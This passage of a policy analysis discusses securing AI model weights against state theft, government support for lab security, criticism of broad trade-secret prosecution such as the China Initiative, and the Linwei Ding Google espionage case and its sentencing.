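Prevention has its clearest advantage over prosecution when the secret is a model's weights, since an arrest does little once the recipient is running the model. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* against the view that AI companies cannot keep out sophisticated state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He accepts that companies will struggle to protect a large share of their research ideas, since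 an engineer can pass one on in a sentence or two. But weights are enormous, and almost nobody needs direct access to them, because users and most researchers only need to send the model questions and get answers. A company can therefore keep the weights in a sealed system and let only small amounts of data out.

The size of a model's weights helps protect them. If a company lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the system that holds a one-terabyte model, a thief needs 100 days to get the weights out. At the same rate, a thief could take 2,000 pages of documents (perhaps 20 megabytes) in about three minutes. The limit must still be high enough to serve the company's customers. Some of the 32 experts interviewed for the study *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) called such limits incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

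The study defines five security levels by the attackers that each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security practices |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Multifactor authentication; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal insiders | Software that makes copying weights difficult; regular sweeps for hidden devices |
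| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; a ban on unauthorised devices |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access |

In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet reach level 5. The experts agreed much less about the top levels than about the bottom ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

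By mid-2026 the leading companies were at roughly level 3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Anthropic had also adopted some measures at or near level 4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting outgoing data. A 2025 estimate had put every company below level 3. Both assessments come from outsiders with limited information, but they agree that a capable state could probably get in. *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, also describes most of the leading companies as vulnerable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn RAND's top level into detailed requirements, reached its first revision only in May 2026.

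The companies have the money for better security, but Brundage says they hold back mainly because it would slow them down. Research slows when fewer people can work with the weights, and no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. A company that tightened security alone could lose its lead or its researchers. And if spies copy the weights and the public never finds out, the theft harms national security but may not harm the company at all. These incentives weaken the case for leaving protection entirely to the companies.

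Research ideas are even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways such ideas can leak, including a brief conversation and a glance at a screen. It mainly recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people hold a complete idea. At the highest levels of security, this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on remote work and travel, which many researchers would refuse. The argument that prevention works better than prosecution is therefore much weaker for ideas than for weights.

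### Government help that is not prosecution

The government can help prevent thefts without charging anyone. An agency can warn a company about a spy, help it vet staff, test its defences or write a security standard. These measures don't require a suspect or proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they can work against thieves who will never face an American court.

Some of this help is a subsidy too. If the FBI advised OpenAI on locks and passwords, taxpayers would be paying for something OpenAI could buy. But no company can buy classified intelligence, and OpenAI's proposals for federal AI policy list access to it among the capabilities that no private company can replicate. A sensible division would have companies pay for the security they can buy and agencies supply what only the government has.

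CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can at least pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. The Cipher Brief proposes giving the industry a lead agency, as electricity has in the Energy Department, and a centre where companies would share information about threats. Vetting staff is harder. Brundage thinks the companies could not require security clearances for everyone, because too many key staff are not American citizens. Arnold would require clearances only for work on high-risk models, which might avoid most of the problem.

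Brundage also wants public money for research on shared tools, such as chips that keep weights encrypted while a model runs. A company has little reason to pay for this research by itself, because doing so would help its rivals. Mandatory standards would deal with the competitive pressure more directly, because every company would slow down together. But another RAND study warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation and keep small firms out.

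So far the government has done more to test models than to test how well companies guard them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of 2 June then told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). These tests can show which models most need guarding, but not whether companies guard them well. The government does seem to want strict security while it holds the models itself. Fortune (2026) reports that an unpublished federal framework would keep them in high-security environments, with detailed access logs, during a 30-day review.

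The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does little to fill this gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The first layer covers dangerous abilities and models that hack into other systems. In this account, none of the four layers requires a company to protect its weights from theft.

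The accord is also voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no means of enforcing it, and that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January 2027. The companies could easily pay those auditors to test how well they guard their weights too.

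## The case against broad criminal enforcement

Some critics would oppose broad criminal enforcement of trade-secret law even if it cost taxpayers nothing. They argue that aggressive prosecution leads to charges against innocent people, discourages engineers from changing jobs, and strengthens big companies against their own staff. Most still want thieves punished, but they disagree with supporters about which cases deserve a criminal charge and how much evidence agents should have before making an arrest.

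### The wrong blueprint

In May 2015, a dozen armed FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the chairman of Temple University's physics department, at his home. Prosecutors accused him of emailing colleagues in China the design of a secret device called a pocket heater. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) recounts that when they finally showed him the email, the attached blueprints turned out to be of a different device, whose patent was public. Prosecutors dropped all charges, but by then the university had removed Xi as chairman and barred him from speaking to certain colleagues.

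Xi could have cleared this up in minutes if the agents had shown him the email before arresting him. Agents could easily make the same mistake at an AI company, because engineers' laptops are full of both secret code and code copied from public sources, and few agents can tell them apart.

Investigators do have a reason not to warn suspects, who might flee. David Yen Lee, who stole paint formulas from the American company Valspar, already had a job at a Chinese competitor and a one-way ticket to Shanghai when agents arrested him. Kim suggests that prosecutors judge the risk of flight person by person, based on factors such as family, property and travel plans. If they mainly fear that a suspect will destroy evidence, they can search his home without arresting him, because evidence that justifies an arrest usually justifies a search warrant too.

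### The China Initiative

The best-known example of the harm critics fear is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018. Its official goals, as reproduced by USC, included identifying priority trade-secret cases, giving investigators enough resources to finish them, and developing a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", such as university researchers whom China might recruit to pass on technology.

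Few of the university cases were about theft. Prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, and Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that the overwhelming majority faced charges over errors in government paperwork or alleged false statements. Typically, a professor had applied for American research money without mentioning a post or grant in China. The law professor Elizabeth Rowe found that prosecutors charged none of the professors she studied with economic espionage.

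Many of the cases ended badly for the government. Feng (2024) reports that about 90% of the more than 70 cases involved people who were ethnically Chinese, and that only about a quarter were convicted, usually on much lesser charges. A low conviction rate can be misleading because some defendants were abroad and never came to trial. Accounts of the cases against academics conflict. Law360 counted more dismissals than convictions, while Rowe writes that almost all the professors were convicted of some crime. The two probably counted different groups at different times.

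Some prosecutions also failed. A jury found Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, guilty on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court reversed the fourth in 2024. Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance* reports that in January 2022 the government dropped its case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and admitted that it could no longer prove the charges.

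The department ended the programme a month later. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, its national security chief, Olsen (2022), said that genuine security concerns had driven the work, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to that country. He added that the loss of trust could itself damage national security, because China's government targets these communities as victims.

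Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to revive the China Initiative. McKenzie's *House Pushes to Resurrect China Initiative* (2024) reports that the House passed a bill in September 2024, by 237 votes to 180, to reinstate it under a new name. The bill did not become law. A year later, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending package with instructions to revive the programme. A letter from Chu and Hirono, two Democratic members of Congress who opposed the plan, quotes the instruction to re-establish an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* reports that the Republican Tom Cole defended the plan as necessary to counter Chinese theft of technology. Lawmakers had removed the instruction by January 2026, according to Asian American Scholar Forum's *Coalition of Over 80 Asian American Advocacy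 Organizations Secure Removal* (2026).

Investigations may be rising without a formal programme. In *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, Seth (2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now at a private law firm, describing a "large uptick" in cases involving researchers with links to China, most of which have not led to charges. Fisher was talking partly about his own caseload, so this is thin evidence of a national trend. But an investigation can do a lot of harm without a charge, for example if agents search someone's home or stop them at the border.

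Supporters of tougher enforcement think the threat justifies more cases. Tromblay (2025) describes Chinese espionage as systemic and insiders as its most damaging channel. After Linwei Ding's conviction, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) argued that prosecutors should pay more attention to such cases. Ding's case involved thousands of pages copied from a company, so prosecutors could bring more cases like it without again prosecuting professors over their grant forms. The China Initiative's record is strong evidence against using criminal law to enforce paperwork rules, but weaker evidence against prosecuting theft.

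### Who faces charges under the Economic Espionage Act

Studies of defendants under the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) bear more directly on theft. For a 2018 study, Kim searched federal court records from 1997 to 2015 and found 136 EEA cases with 187 individual defendants. The records rarely state a defendant's race, so he inferred it from names and checked unclear ones against news reports and Facebook. The share of defendants with Chinese names rose from 17% before 2009 to 52% afterwards.

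Kim then counted defendants as "possibly innocent" if a jury acquitted them, prosecutors dropped every charge against them, or they pleaded guilty only to making false statements. This group made up 21% of Chinese defendants and 11% of those with Western names.

Two later studies used more cases. In *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, Kim (2021) worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, to extend his earlier count. In *Red Scare?*, the economists Fang and Li (2021) added cases from Justice Department press releases and counted only dismissals and acquittals.

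| Study | Defendants | Period | Failed cases, Chinese names | Failed cases, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's 2018 study | 187 | 1997–2015 | 21% | 11% (Western names) |
| Kim's 2021 study | 276 | 1996–2020 | 25% | 11% (Western names) |
| Fang and Li | 419, including 35 companies | 1996–mid-2021 | 30% | 18% (all others) |

The three samples overlap heavily, so they are not three independent confirmations. The numbers are also small. The 21% in the first study is ten people, and a few different outcomes could have removed most of the gap.

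### What the figures show about bias

The rise in Chinese defendants does not by itself prove bias. Nobody knows how many trade secrets people of each background steal, so there is no way to say whether 52% is too high. Chinese companies may have stolen more after 2009, or the FBI may have looked harder for thefts that benefited China. If the FBI looked harder at one group, it would catch more thieves in that group and miss more in others.

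The longer sentences for defendants of Chinese descent are also hard to interpret. In Kim's 2021 figures, those convicted received 27 months on average, compared with 12 for convicted defendants with Western names. Federal sentences depend heavily on the value of what the defendant stole, and Kim could not compare that value between the two groups.

The failed cases are more revealing. Fang and Li reason that if prosecutors charge Chinese suspects on weaker evidence, a higher share of those cases should fail. They found that 30 of 99 closed cases against defendants with Chinese names failed (30%), compared with 39 of 215 against everyone else (18%).

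But a higher failure rate can arise without prejudice. Suppose prosecutors charge anyone with at least a 70% chance of conviction, whichever group they belong to. In one group, half the cases have a 95% chance and half have a 70% chance, so 17.5% fail. In another, only a fifth have a 95% chance and the rest have a 70% chance, so 25% fail. Cases connected with China could resemble the second group, because prosecutors often can't obtain witnesses and records there. Fang and Li tried to account for this by examining borderline cases separately, and the gap remained. This supports their argument if they identified the borderline cases correctly.

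Fugitives complicate the comparison too. Fang and Li left 33 of them out of the failure rates, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If all 33 were counted as convicted, the failure rates would be 24% for Chinese-named defendants and 17% for others, a much smaller gap. But some fugitives may be innocent. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee, stayed in China for five years after her indictment. When she returned to face trial, the jury acquitted her on every count.

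Mulvenon replies to Kim most directly in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*. He disputes Kim's methods and argues that nationality, rather than ethnicity, is the key to understanding technology theft connected with China. However, Fang and Li found that even among American citizens, prosecutors charged Chinese Americans with more counts of trade-secret theft than others, but courts found both groups guilty on about the same number.

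Counts of EEA cases also omit the many people of Asian descent whom prosecutors charged under other laws, as the civil liberties lawyers Gorski and Toomey (2021) point out in *Commentary on Andrew Kim's White Paper*. Prosecutors charged Xi, for example, with wire fraud.

These studies indicate that EEA charges against people with Chinese names probably fail more often, but they do not show whether the cause is prejudice, early arrests or missing evidence. Each of these explanations is a reason to check the evidence more closely before an arrest.

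### Skill that leaves with the engineer

Critics also worry about how broad enforcement would affect people who change jobs. Suppose an engineer spends three years training models and learns that a certain way of mixing the training data always fails. When a colleague at her next company proposes it, she advises against it. Her old employer might call that knowledge a trade secret, even though she would consider it part of her experience and could not choose to forget it.

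Villasenor (2025), a law professor and engineer, told Congress in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* that trade secrets are vital to American AI, but that companies can claim them too broadly. He argued that such claims could discourage people from leaving established AI companies to found their own.

AI makes the line harder to draw. Villasenor argues that a company can own a secret that none of its staff understands, such as a method that its AI system developed by itself. He would still require a company that sues to describe the method in detail, because otherwise the defendant cannot know what he is accused of taking. This requirement seems even more important when the defendant could go to prison.

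Research on worker mobility gives critics some support. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian attributed part of Silicon Valley's success over the Boston area to engineers who moved freely between companies and took ideas with them. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that after Michigan began to enforce noncompete agreements, inventors there became less likely to change jobs, especially those with narrow specialisms. Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) found that innovation suffered where courts let employers block a move on the grounds that the employee would inevitably use the employer's secrets.

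However, Png (2017) found that large companies spent more on research after states strengthened their trade-secret laws, which fits the usual argument for protecting secrets. All these studies concern civil law. The Justice Department files only about 10 to 15 EEA cases a year, according to Fang and Li, so prosecutions can greatly affect mobility only if they frighten people who are never charged.

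A few cases can frighten many people, and at least one prosecutor welcomed that effect. Kim's 2021 study quotes Andrew Lelling, then the chief federal prosecutor in Massachusetts, as saying of letters that asked about researchers' ties to China, "you want a little bit of fear out there". In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese American academics that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, and those who had thought about leaving may not leave.

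The effect on publication is harder to measure, because the leading AI companies already publish less than they used to for commercial reasons. A university researcher might drop a Chinese co-author or hold back a result until a lawyer has read it. But universities have few trade secrets to steal, because their researchers want to publish. Only 3% of the EEA cases in Kim's 2021 study involved academic or government research institutions, so prosecutors could leave open research almost entirely alone without giving up many theft cases.

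Fear of prosecution can also make thefts harder to detect. Colleagues may be the first to notice that a foreign recruiter is asking odd questions, but they may not call the FBI if they expect to become suspects. Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist, cooperated with investigators, who asked when she had last seen a former classmate. She answered "I think, 2011". The correct year was 2012, and prosecutors charged her with making a false statement. They later dropped all the charges against her. A lawyer who knew of her case might well advise an innocent engineer not to talk to investigators.

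### Whether companies can use prosecutors

Trade-secret cases carry a real risk of capture, in which a public agency comes to serve the industry it deals with. The risk arises because the alleged victim supplies much of the evidence. The company decides which thefts to report, explains why the information was secret and estimates what it was worth.

The case of Sergey Aleynikov, the Goldman Sachs programmer, shows how a company's claims can become part of a prosecution. At his bail hearing in 2009, the prosecutor told the judge that, according to the bank, someone could use the code to manipulate markets unfairly. Aleynikov spent about a year in prison before an appeals court reversed his federal conviction. Goldman's complaint had a basis, since Aleynikov had taken the code, but the prosecutor had little chance to check the claim about markets so early in the case.

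A large AI company could use a criminal referral against a rival in much the same way. Even if prosecutors never filed charges, investors might avoid a start-up whose founder was under investigation, and the large company's other employees might decide not to leave. Dreyfuss and Lobel (2016) argue that a legal system designed to protect established companies cannot also be the best system for innovation. Many EEA cases involve domestic disputes. In 42% of the cases in Kim's 2021 study, prosecutors alleged that the theft was meant to benefit an American person or business.

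No AI company is known to have used a false claim to get prosecutors to pursue a rival. Prosecutors can refuse a referral, and under the Justice Department's manual they should consider whether a civil suit would be enough. In the Waymo case, a judge rather than the company asked prosecutors to investigate Anthony Levandowski. The risk that companies will capture prosecutors is a reason to check companies' claims independently, but there is little evidence so far that capture has distorted AI cases.

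### Whistleblowers and safety secrets

An employee who reports wrongdoing often has to reveal confidential information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) gives employees, contractors and consultants immunity for disclosing a trade secret in a confidential report to officials or lawyers, or in a court filing under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, again under seal. Employers that don't mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if they sue the employee under the DTSA.

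The protection does not always end a dispute quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed immunity, but the judge refused to dismiss the suit early because the court did not yet know what the employee had taken or how he planned to use it.

A larger problem for AI is that dangerous conduct may be legal. An engineer who thinks her company is about to release an unsafe model may have no violation to report. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because many AI risks were not yet regulated. In September 2025, California passed a law that protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

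A whistleblower who only wants to warn the public faces less danger from prosecutors than from a civil suit, because prosecutors, unlike a company that sues, must prove that she intended someone to profit. An employee may stay silent simply because she cannot afford a lawyer.

Companies can also use trade secrecy to limit what they tell the public. In 2025, Hattingh examined four state AI transparency bills that would have required developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. As drafted, the bills let companies remove whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets and gave no way to challenge the removals. He proposed requiring disclosure when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and letting state attorneys general contest removals.

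Villasenor worries about the opposite danger. He told Congress that a government database describing how companies protect their model weights would immediately attract foreign hackers. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the public can learn that a model failed a safety test without knowing where the company stores its weights.

Disclosure rules would also widen the DTSA's protection for whistleblowers. If the law required a company to report a failed test, an employee who suspected it of hiding one could take the evidence to a state official in confidence, because she would be reporting a suspected violation of law.

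### What critics would still prosecute

Most opponents of broad enforcement would accept a narrower policy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2021) concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that the danger from foreign-born spies does not justify banning immigration from China, but does justify continuing to exclude potential spies under existing law. Under Olsen's replacement for the China Initiative, prosecutors in academic cases were to weigh the evidence of intent, the importance of any false statement and the connection to national or economic security, and then consider whether a civil or administrative remedy was more suitable.

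Kim would require a second prosecutor to review a case before anyone files charges. He would also bar prosecutors, in most cases, from charging a person with false statements after finding no evidence of espionage. Under both rules, prosecutors could still charge a thief when they have good evidence.

Other limits would change which thefts prosecutors can pursue.

| Limit on prosecution | What it would still cover | What it would give up |
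|---|---|---|
| Only when records prove that the suspect copied files | An engineer who uploads weights to a private account | A training method that someone memorised and sold |
| Only when a foreign state directed the theft | An insider working for an intelligence service | An engineer who takes weights to a private start-up abroad, or a criminal gang |
| Only when a civil suit would not work | A thief who has left the country or cannot pay | An engineer who joins a rich American rival |

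Limiting criminal enforcement to state-directed theft would exclude too much. A criminal gang that stole model weights would go free. Ding would also have gone free, because only his convictions for ordinary trade-secret theft survived.

Requiring proof of copying is more promising. It would protect engineers who take only their experience to a new job, while covering nearly every theft of weights, since nobody can memorise them. It would not have protected Xi, who had sent a file. Preventing a case like his would also require an independent expert to confirm, before any arrest, that the file contained a secret.

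## Whether prosecutors can prove these cases

Prosecutors could prove that Linwei Ding copied Google's files because agents found more than 1,000 of the company's confidential files in his personal account. They had much more trouble proving whom he meant to benefit.

### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helps graphics chips (GPUs) run AI models efficiently in its data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. According to the Department of Justice's 2025 indictment, he pasted material from Google's documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. This method helped him avoid Google's software for monitoring file transfers. He started on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year.

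The seven categories of secrets covered the AI chips that Google designs itself, the machines it builds around those chips and around GPUs, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data between them. The files described how to build the kind of data centre that trains a model, but none of the categories included a model's weights.

The case against a former Google engineer involved 1,255 documents, totaling roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors relied on 105 of them, about one in twelve, rather than trying to prove that all of them were secret. This let prosecutors choose the documents whose secrecy was easiest to defend.

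### His Chinese ventures

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent that winter in China and met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to the incubator MiraclePlus, which the United States later sanctioned. He did not tell Google about either company.

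He presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing on 24 November 2023. The Wire China describes the product as a networking system that could combine thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. Five days later, he circulated a company document that mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Google noticed Ding in December, when he uploaded more files from China to a second account. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. Google learned of the investor presentation on 29 December, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. Its cameras had recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. FBI agents searched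 his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

### From four counts to fourteen

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. A February 2025 indictment raised the total to fourteen, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories of trade secrets.

Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the statute requires neither, despite the word "espionage" in its title, Courthouse News reports. The ruling was a significant win for prosecutors because the Ninth Circuit's comment on its jury instruction had suggested a narrower reading.

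The judge had doubts about the case even then. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that he said at a hearing in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved another country. In his June order, according to Law360, he called the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "dubious". But a judge ruling on such a motion before trial considers only whether the indictment describes a crime, and leaves the strength of the evidence for later.

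### The trial

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the prosecution's evidence at the 11-day trial in January 2026. Ding had told potential investors several times that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His presentations cited China's national AI policies. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, saying he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors also said he meant to help two state-controlled entities by working on a supercomputer and custom AI chips.

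Ding's defence argued that he never used the documents. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", and that nothing showed he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government.

The jury deliberated for about three hours and convicted him on all fourteen counts on 29 January. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

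Ding's lawyers then asked for an acquittal or a new trial, arguing in part that prosecutors had removed potential jurors of Chinese descent because of their race. MLex's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage loses bid* (2026) reports that Chhabria rejected this argument on 12 June because he found the prosecutors' other reasons for removing them credible.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

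Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. He cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Intent to benefit was enough, so it did not matter that Ding's company never built anything.

The espionage counts had a problem of timing.

| Period | What Ding did with Google's files | What he was planning |
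|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to spring 2023 | Uploaded them to his personal account | To work for Rongshu, then to start Zhisuan |
| September to December 2023 | Downloaded them to his own computer, in December | To work with state-controlled entities and join a talent programme |

The law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant intended or knew, at the time of the theft, that a foreign government would benefit. The indictment dated every count between June 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence about the Chinese state came from autumn 2023. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

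Prosecutors answered that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese state, so the later evidence showed what he had intended all along. They also argued that the December 2023 download was part of the same continuing crime, and that the plans for state partnerships clearly existed by then. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury that Ding committed theft in December. Fondo said that prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences".

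Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts on 20 August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give anyone in the government a trade secret. He found that, at most, Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023.

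The timing seems the stronger ground. A ministry benefits from buying a better supercomputer, so a thief who plans from the start to sell to ministries could well know that his theft will help the state. But Ding apparently formed that plan after he had the files.

Ding's incompetence may also have helped him. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent. An engineer who drifts from one start-up to another leaves little evidence of a settled plan to help a government.

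Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by drafting the counts differently. Ding still had the files in December 2023, and possessing them was also a crime. If a count had covered that month and prosecutors had asked the jury in closing to consider it, the possession and the state plans would have fallen in the same period. Chhabria could not then have said that the evidence of benefit came too late, though he might still have found it too thin.

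### When prosecutors have proved a benefit to a foreign state

Two earlier cases involved much closer ties to a government. Walter Liew, a California businessman, sold Chinese state-owned companies DuPont's trade secrets for making a white pigment. A jury convicted him in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the economic espionage convictions three years later, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) reports. His contracts with those companies gave prosecutors clear evidence of his intent.

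The other defendant, Xiaoqing Zheng, was a turbine engineer at General Electric. In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage. He and a partner had set up turbine businesses in China that received government support. A conspiracy charge concerns what the conspirators agreed to do, so prosecutors can rely on messages about the plan without matching each one to the copying of a particular file. Such a charge would have helped less against Ding, whose messages about the state also came late.

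A state-owned buyer makes the foreign benefit easier to prove, but the buyer itself may be impossible to punish. Liew received a 15-year prison sentence. Prosecutors also charged Pangang, one of the state-owned companies in the Liew case, and Pangang spent years arguing that sovereign immunity protected it. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that the Justice Department dropped the case against Pangang in July 2026 and gave up the right to bring it again.

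### The appeals

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (19 October). If he wins, the theft convictions could be overturned as well.

The government does not appear to have appealed the acquittal, although it had the right to. The Constitution forbids a second trial after an acquittal, but an appeals court could restore the jury's guilty verdict without one. The standard for such an appeal rather favours prosecutors, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls it demanding. The appeals court would consider the question afresh, interpret the evidence in the government's favour and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. The dates in the prosecutors' own indictment would be a greater obstacle than this standard.

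### A sentence of one day less than a year

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google about $189,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. The lower figure is somewhat more likely to be right because Miller wrote for a specialist legal news service within hours of the hearing.

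A sentence one day short of a year is unusual. Federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year, so defence lawyers often ask for a year and a day, which can mean release about seven weeks sooner. Ding's sentence may have been kept under a year because he is a Chinese citizen. Immigration law treats a theft offence as an "aggravated felony" if the sentence is at least a year, which makes deportation very hard to avoid.

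### How financial loss affects a sentence

The sentence for seven counts was less than one year, although each theft count carried a maximum of ten. Federal judges begin with sentencing guidelines, which they must consider but need not follow. The guidelines give each offence a level, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. For theft and fraud, financial loss usually affects the level most.

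Under the guidelines in force when Chhabria sentenced Ding, theft of trade secrets starts at level 6. A thief who knows or intends that the secret will leave the country gets two more levels. The table adds the levels for loss and shows the recommended sentence for someone with no criminal record, leaving out other adjustments such as a reduction for pleading guilty.

| Loss | Levels added for loss | Total level | Recommended sentence |
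|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 0 to 6 months |
| $189,000 | 10 | 18 | 27 to 33 months |
| $5 million | 18 | 26 | 63 to 78 months |
| $1 billion | 30 | 38 | 235 to 293 months |

Choosing the loss figure is difficult. Judges use the greater of the actual loss and the loss the defendant intended. For trade secrets, the guidelines let them estimate loss from what the secret cost to develop or from how much the theft reduced its value. Suppose a company spent $1 billion developing a design, and an engineer copied it but never showed it to anyone. The loss is $1 billion if measured by development cost, but zero if measured by the fall in value, because the company still has the design and no competitor has seen it. Depending on which measure the judge uses, the same theft could lead to probation or to about 20 years in prison.

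Appeals courts have been wary of large loss estimates in trade secret sentencing. Yihao Pu copied trading secrets from two financial firms, including the hedge fund Citadel, and a judge set the loss at about $12 million based on what the secrets cost to develop. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Chicago threw out his three-year sentence because the evidence did not show that he caused or intended a loss of that size. In 2023 another appeals court upheld the convictions of the chemist Xiaorong You but threw out her 14-year sentence because of how the judge calculated the intended loss.

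These rulings make sense if the aim is to punish the harm done to the owner. The best outcome for the public is that agents catch a thief before anyone uses the files, but under these rulings he can then expect a shorter sentence. The loss table counts only the harm he caused or intended, even if the harm he risked was enormous.

Ding's acquittal also mattered for sentencing. When a thief knows or intends that a foreign government will benefit, the guidelines add four levels instead of two and set a minimum of level 14. That minimum would have meant a recommended sentence of at least 15 to 21 months, even with no loss. Since November 2024, the guidelines have also excluded most conduct of which a federal court has acquitted the defendant.

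### Gong and Levandowski

Chenguang Gong pleaded guilty to a single count of the same crime as Ding and received a sentence almost four times as long. Gong, an engineer in California and a citizen of both the United States and China, took more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. According to the US Department of Justice, the files covered technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, tracking ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. The judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution.

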